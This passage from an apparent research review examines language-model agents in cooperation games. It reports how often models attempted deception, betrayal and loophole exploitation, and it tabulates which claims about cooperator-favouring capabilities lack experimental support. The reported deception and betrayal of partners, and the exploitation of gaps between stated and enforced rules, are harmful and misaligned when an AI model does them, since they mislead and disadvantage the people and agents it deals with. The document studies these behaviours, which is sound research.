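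The researchers tried the method on six behaviours with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across 204 scenarios, the models attempted cooperation in 79.6% of games, deception in 54.8%, betrayal in 49.7% and exploitation in 30.3%. In the 60 scenarios where a changed game could be compared with a matching control, the changes raised attempts at the intended behaviour by an average of 10.9 percentage points.

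Gu and colleagues use "exploitation" to mean taking advantage of a loophole or a gap between the stated rules and the enforced ones. An agent that finds a scoring error may therefore count as exploiting without harming any partner. An agent that breaks a promise for gain is an exploiter in the sense used for asymmetric benefit, but this tool would classify its behavior as betrayal. The 30.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often models take advantage of their partners.

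The tool changes an agent's opportunities but not its capabilities, so researchers would have to add the four arms themselves. They would also have to measure payoffs, because the tool's main results count attempts. Some attempts came from confusion. In one game, a model mistook the number of players in a location for a payoff and wrongly concluded that an ally had betrayed it, so it tried to recruit partners. A capability that improved understanding of the rules could change the number of attempts without changing any agent's willingness to cooperate.

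### Which claims have experimental support

None of these experiments ran all four arms with separate cooperators and exploiters. The evidence for the main claims of asymmetric benefit is incomplete, more so for some claims than for others.

| Claim | What researchers have compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning steps help negotiators create value without helping one side more | Negotiations in PieArena with the steps for nobody and for everybody | Separate results for honest and deceitful negotiators |
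| Repetition and records help reciprocators | Games with and without them in *CoopEval* | Agents sorted beforehand into cooperators and exploiters |
| Messages help cooperators | Games with and without messages | Payoffs of honest and dishonest agents in both conditions |
| Punishment helps contributors | Games with and without punishment, mostly among people | Arms in which only one side can punish |
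| Longer memory helps cooperators | Simulated evolution, and language models with different amounts of recall | Arms in which only one side remembers more |
| Better lie detection helps honest agents | The accuracy of detectors | Payoffs with and without a detector |
| Recognising cooperators helps them more than exploiters | All four arms, but only by calculation | An experiment |
| Refundable deposits and bonus terms help honest agents more | Worked examples | An experiment |

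The claim that commitments requiring several parties' consent favour cooperation also rests on theory alone. When the parties' interests coincide completely, the case for coordination skills doesn't require an experiment. Simulated markets already provide evidence that these skills can harm customers.

Researchers have studied unequal access more than the table suggests. Several of the negotiation experiments described earlier paired strong models with weak ones, which is similar to a one-sided arm. But these experiments varied general ability and didn't sort the agents by whether they negotiated honestly.

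Memory is probably the easiest capability to test fully, because researchers can lengthen or shorten the record each agent sees without retraining it. Before running the four arms, they would need to check that their cooperators stop helping a partner that cheats them, because an agent that helps regardless of what it remembers has no use for a better memory. Gemma 3 12B may be a poor choice of cooperator, since its cooperation barely changed with the length of the record.
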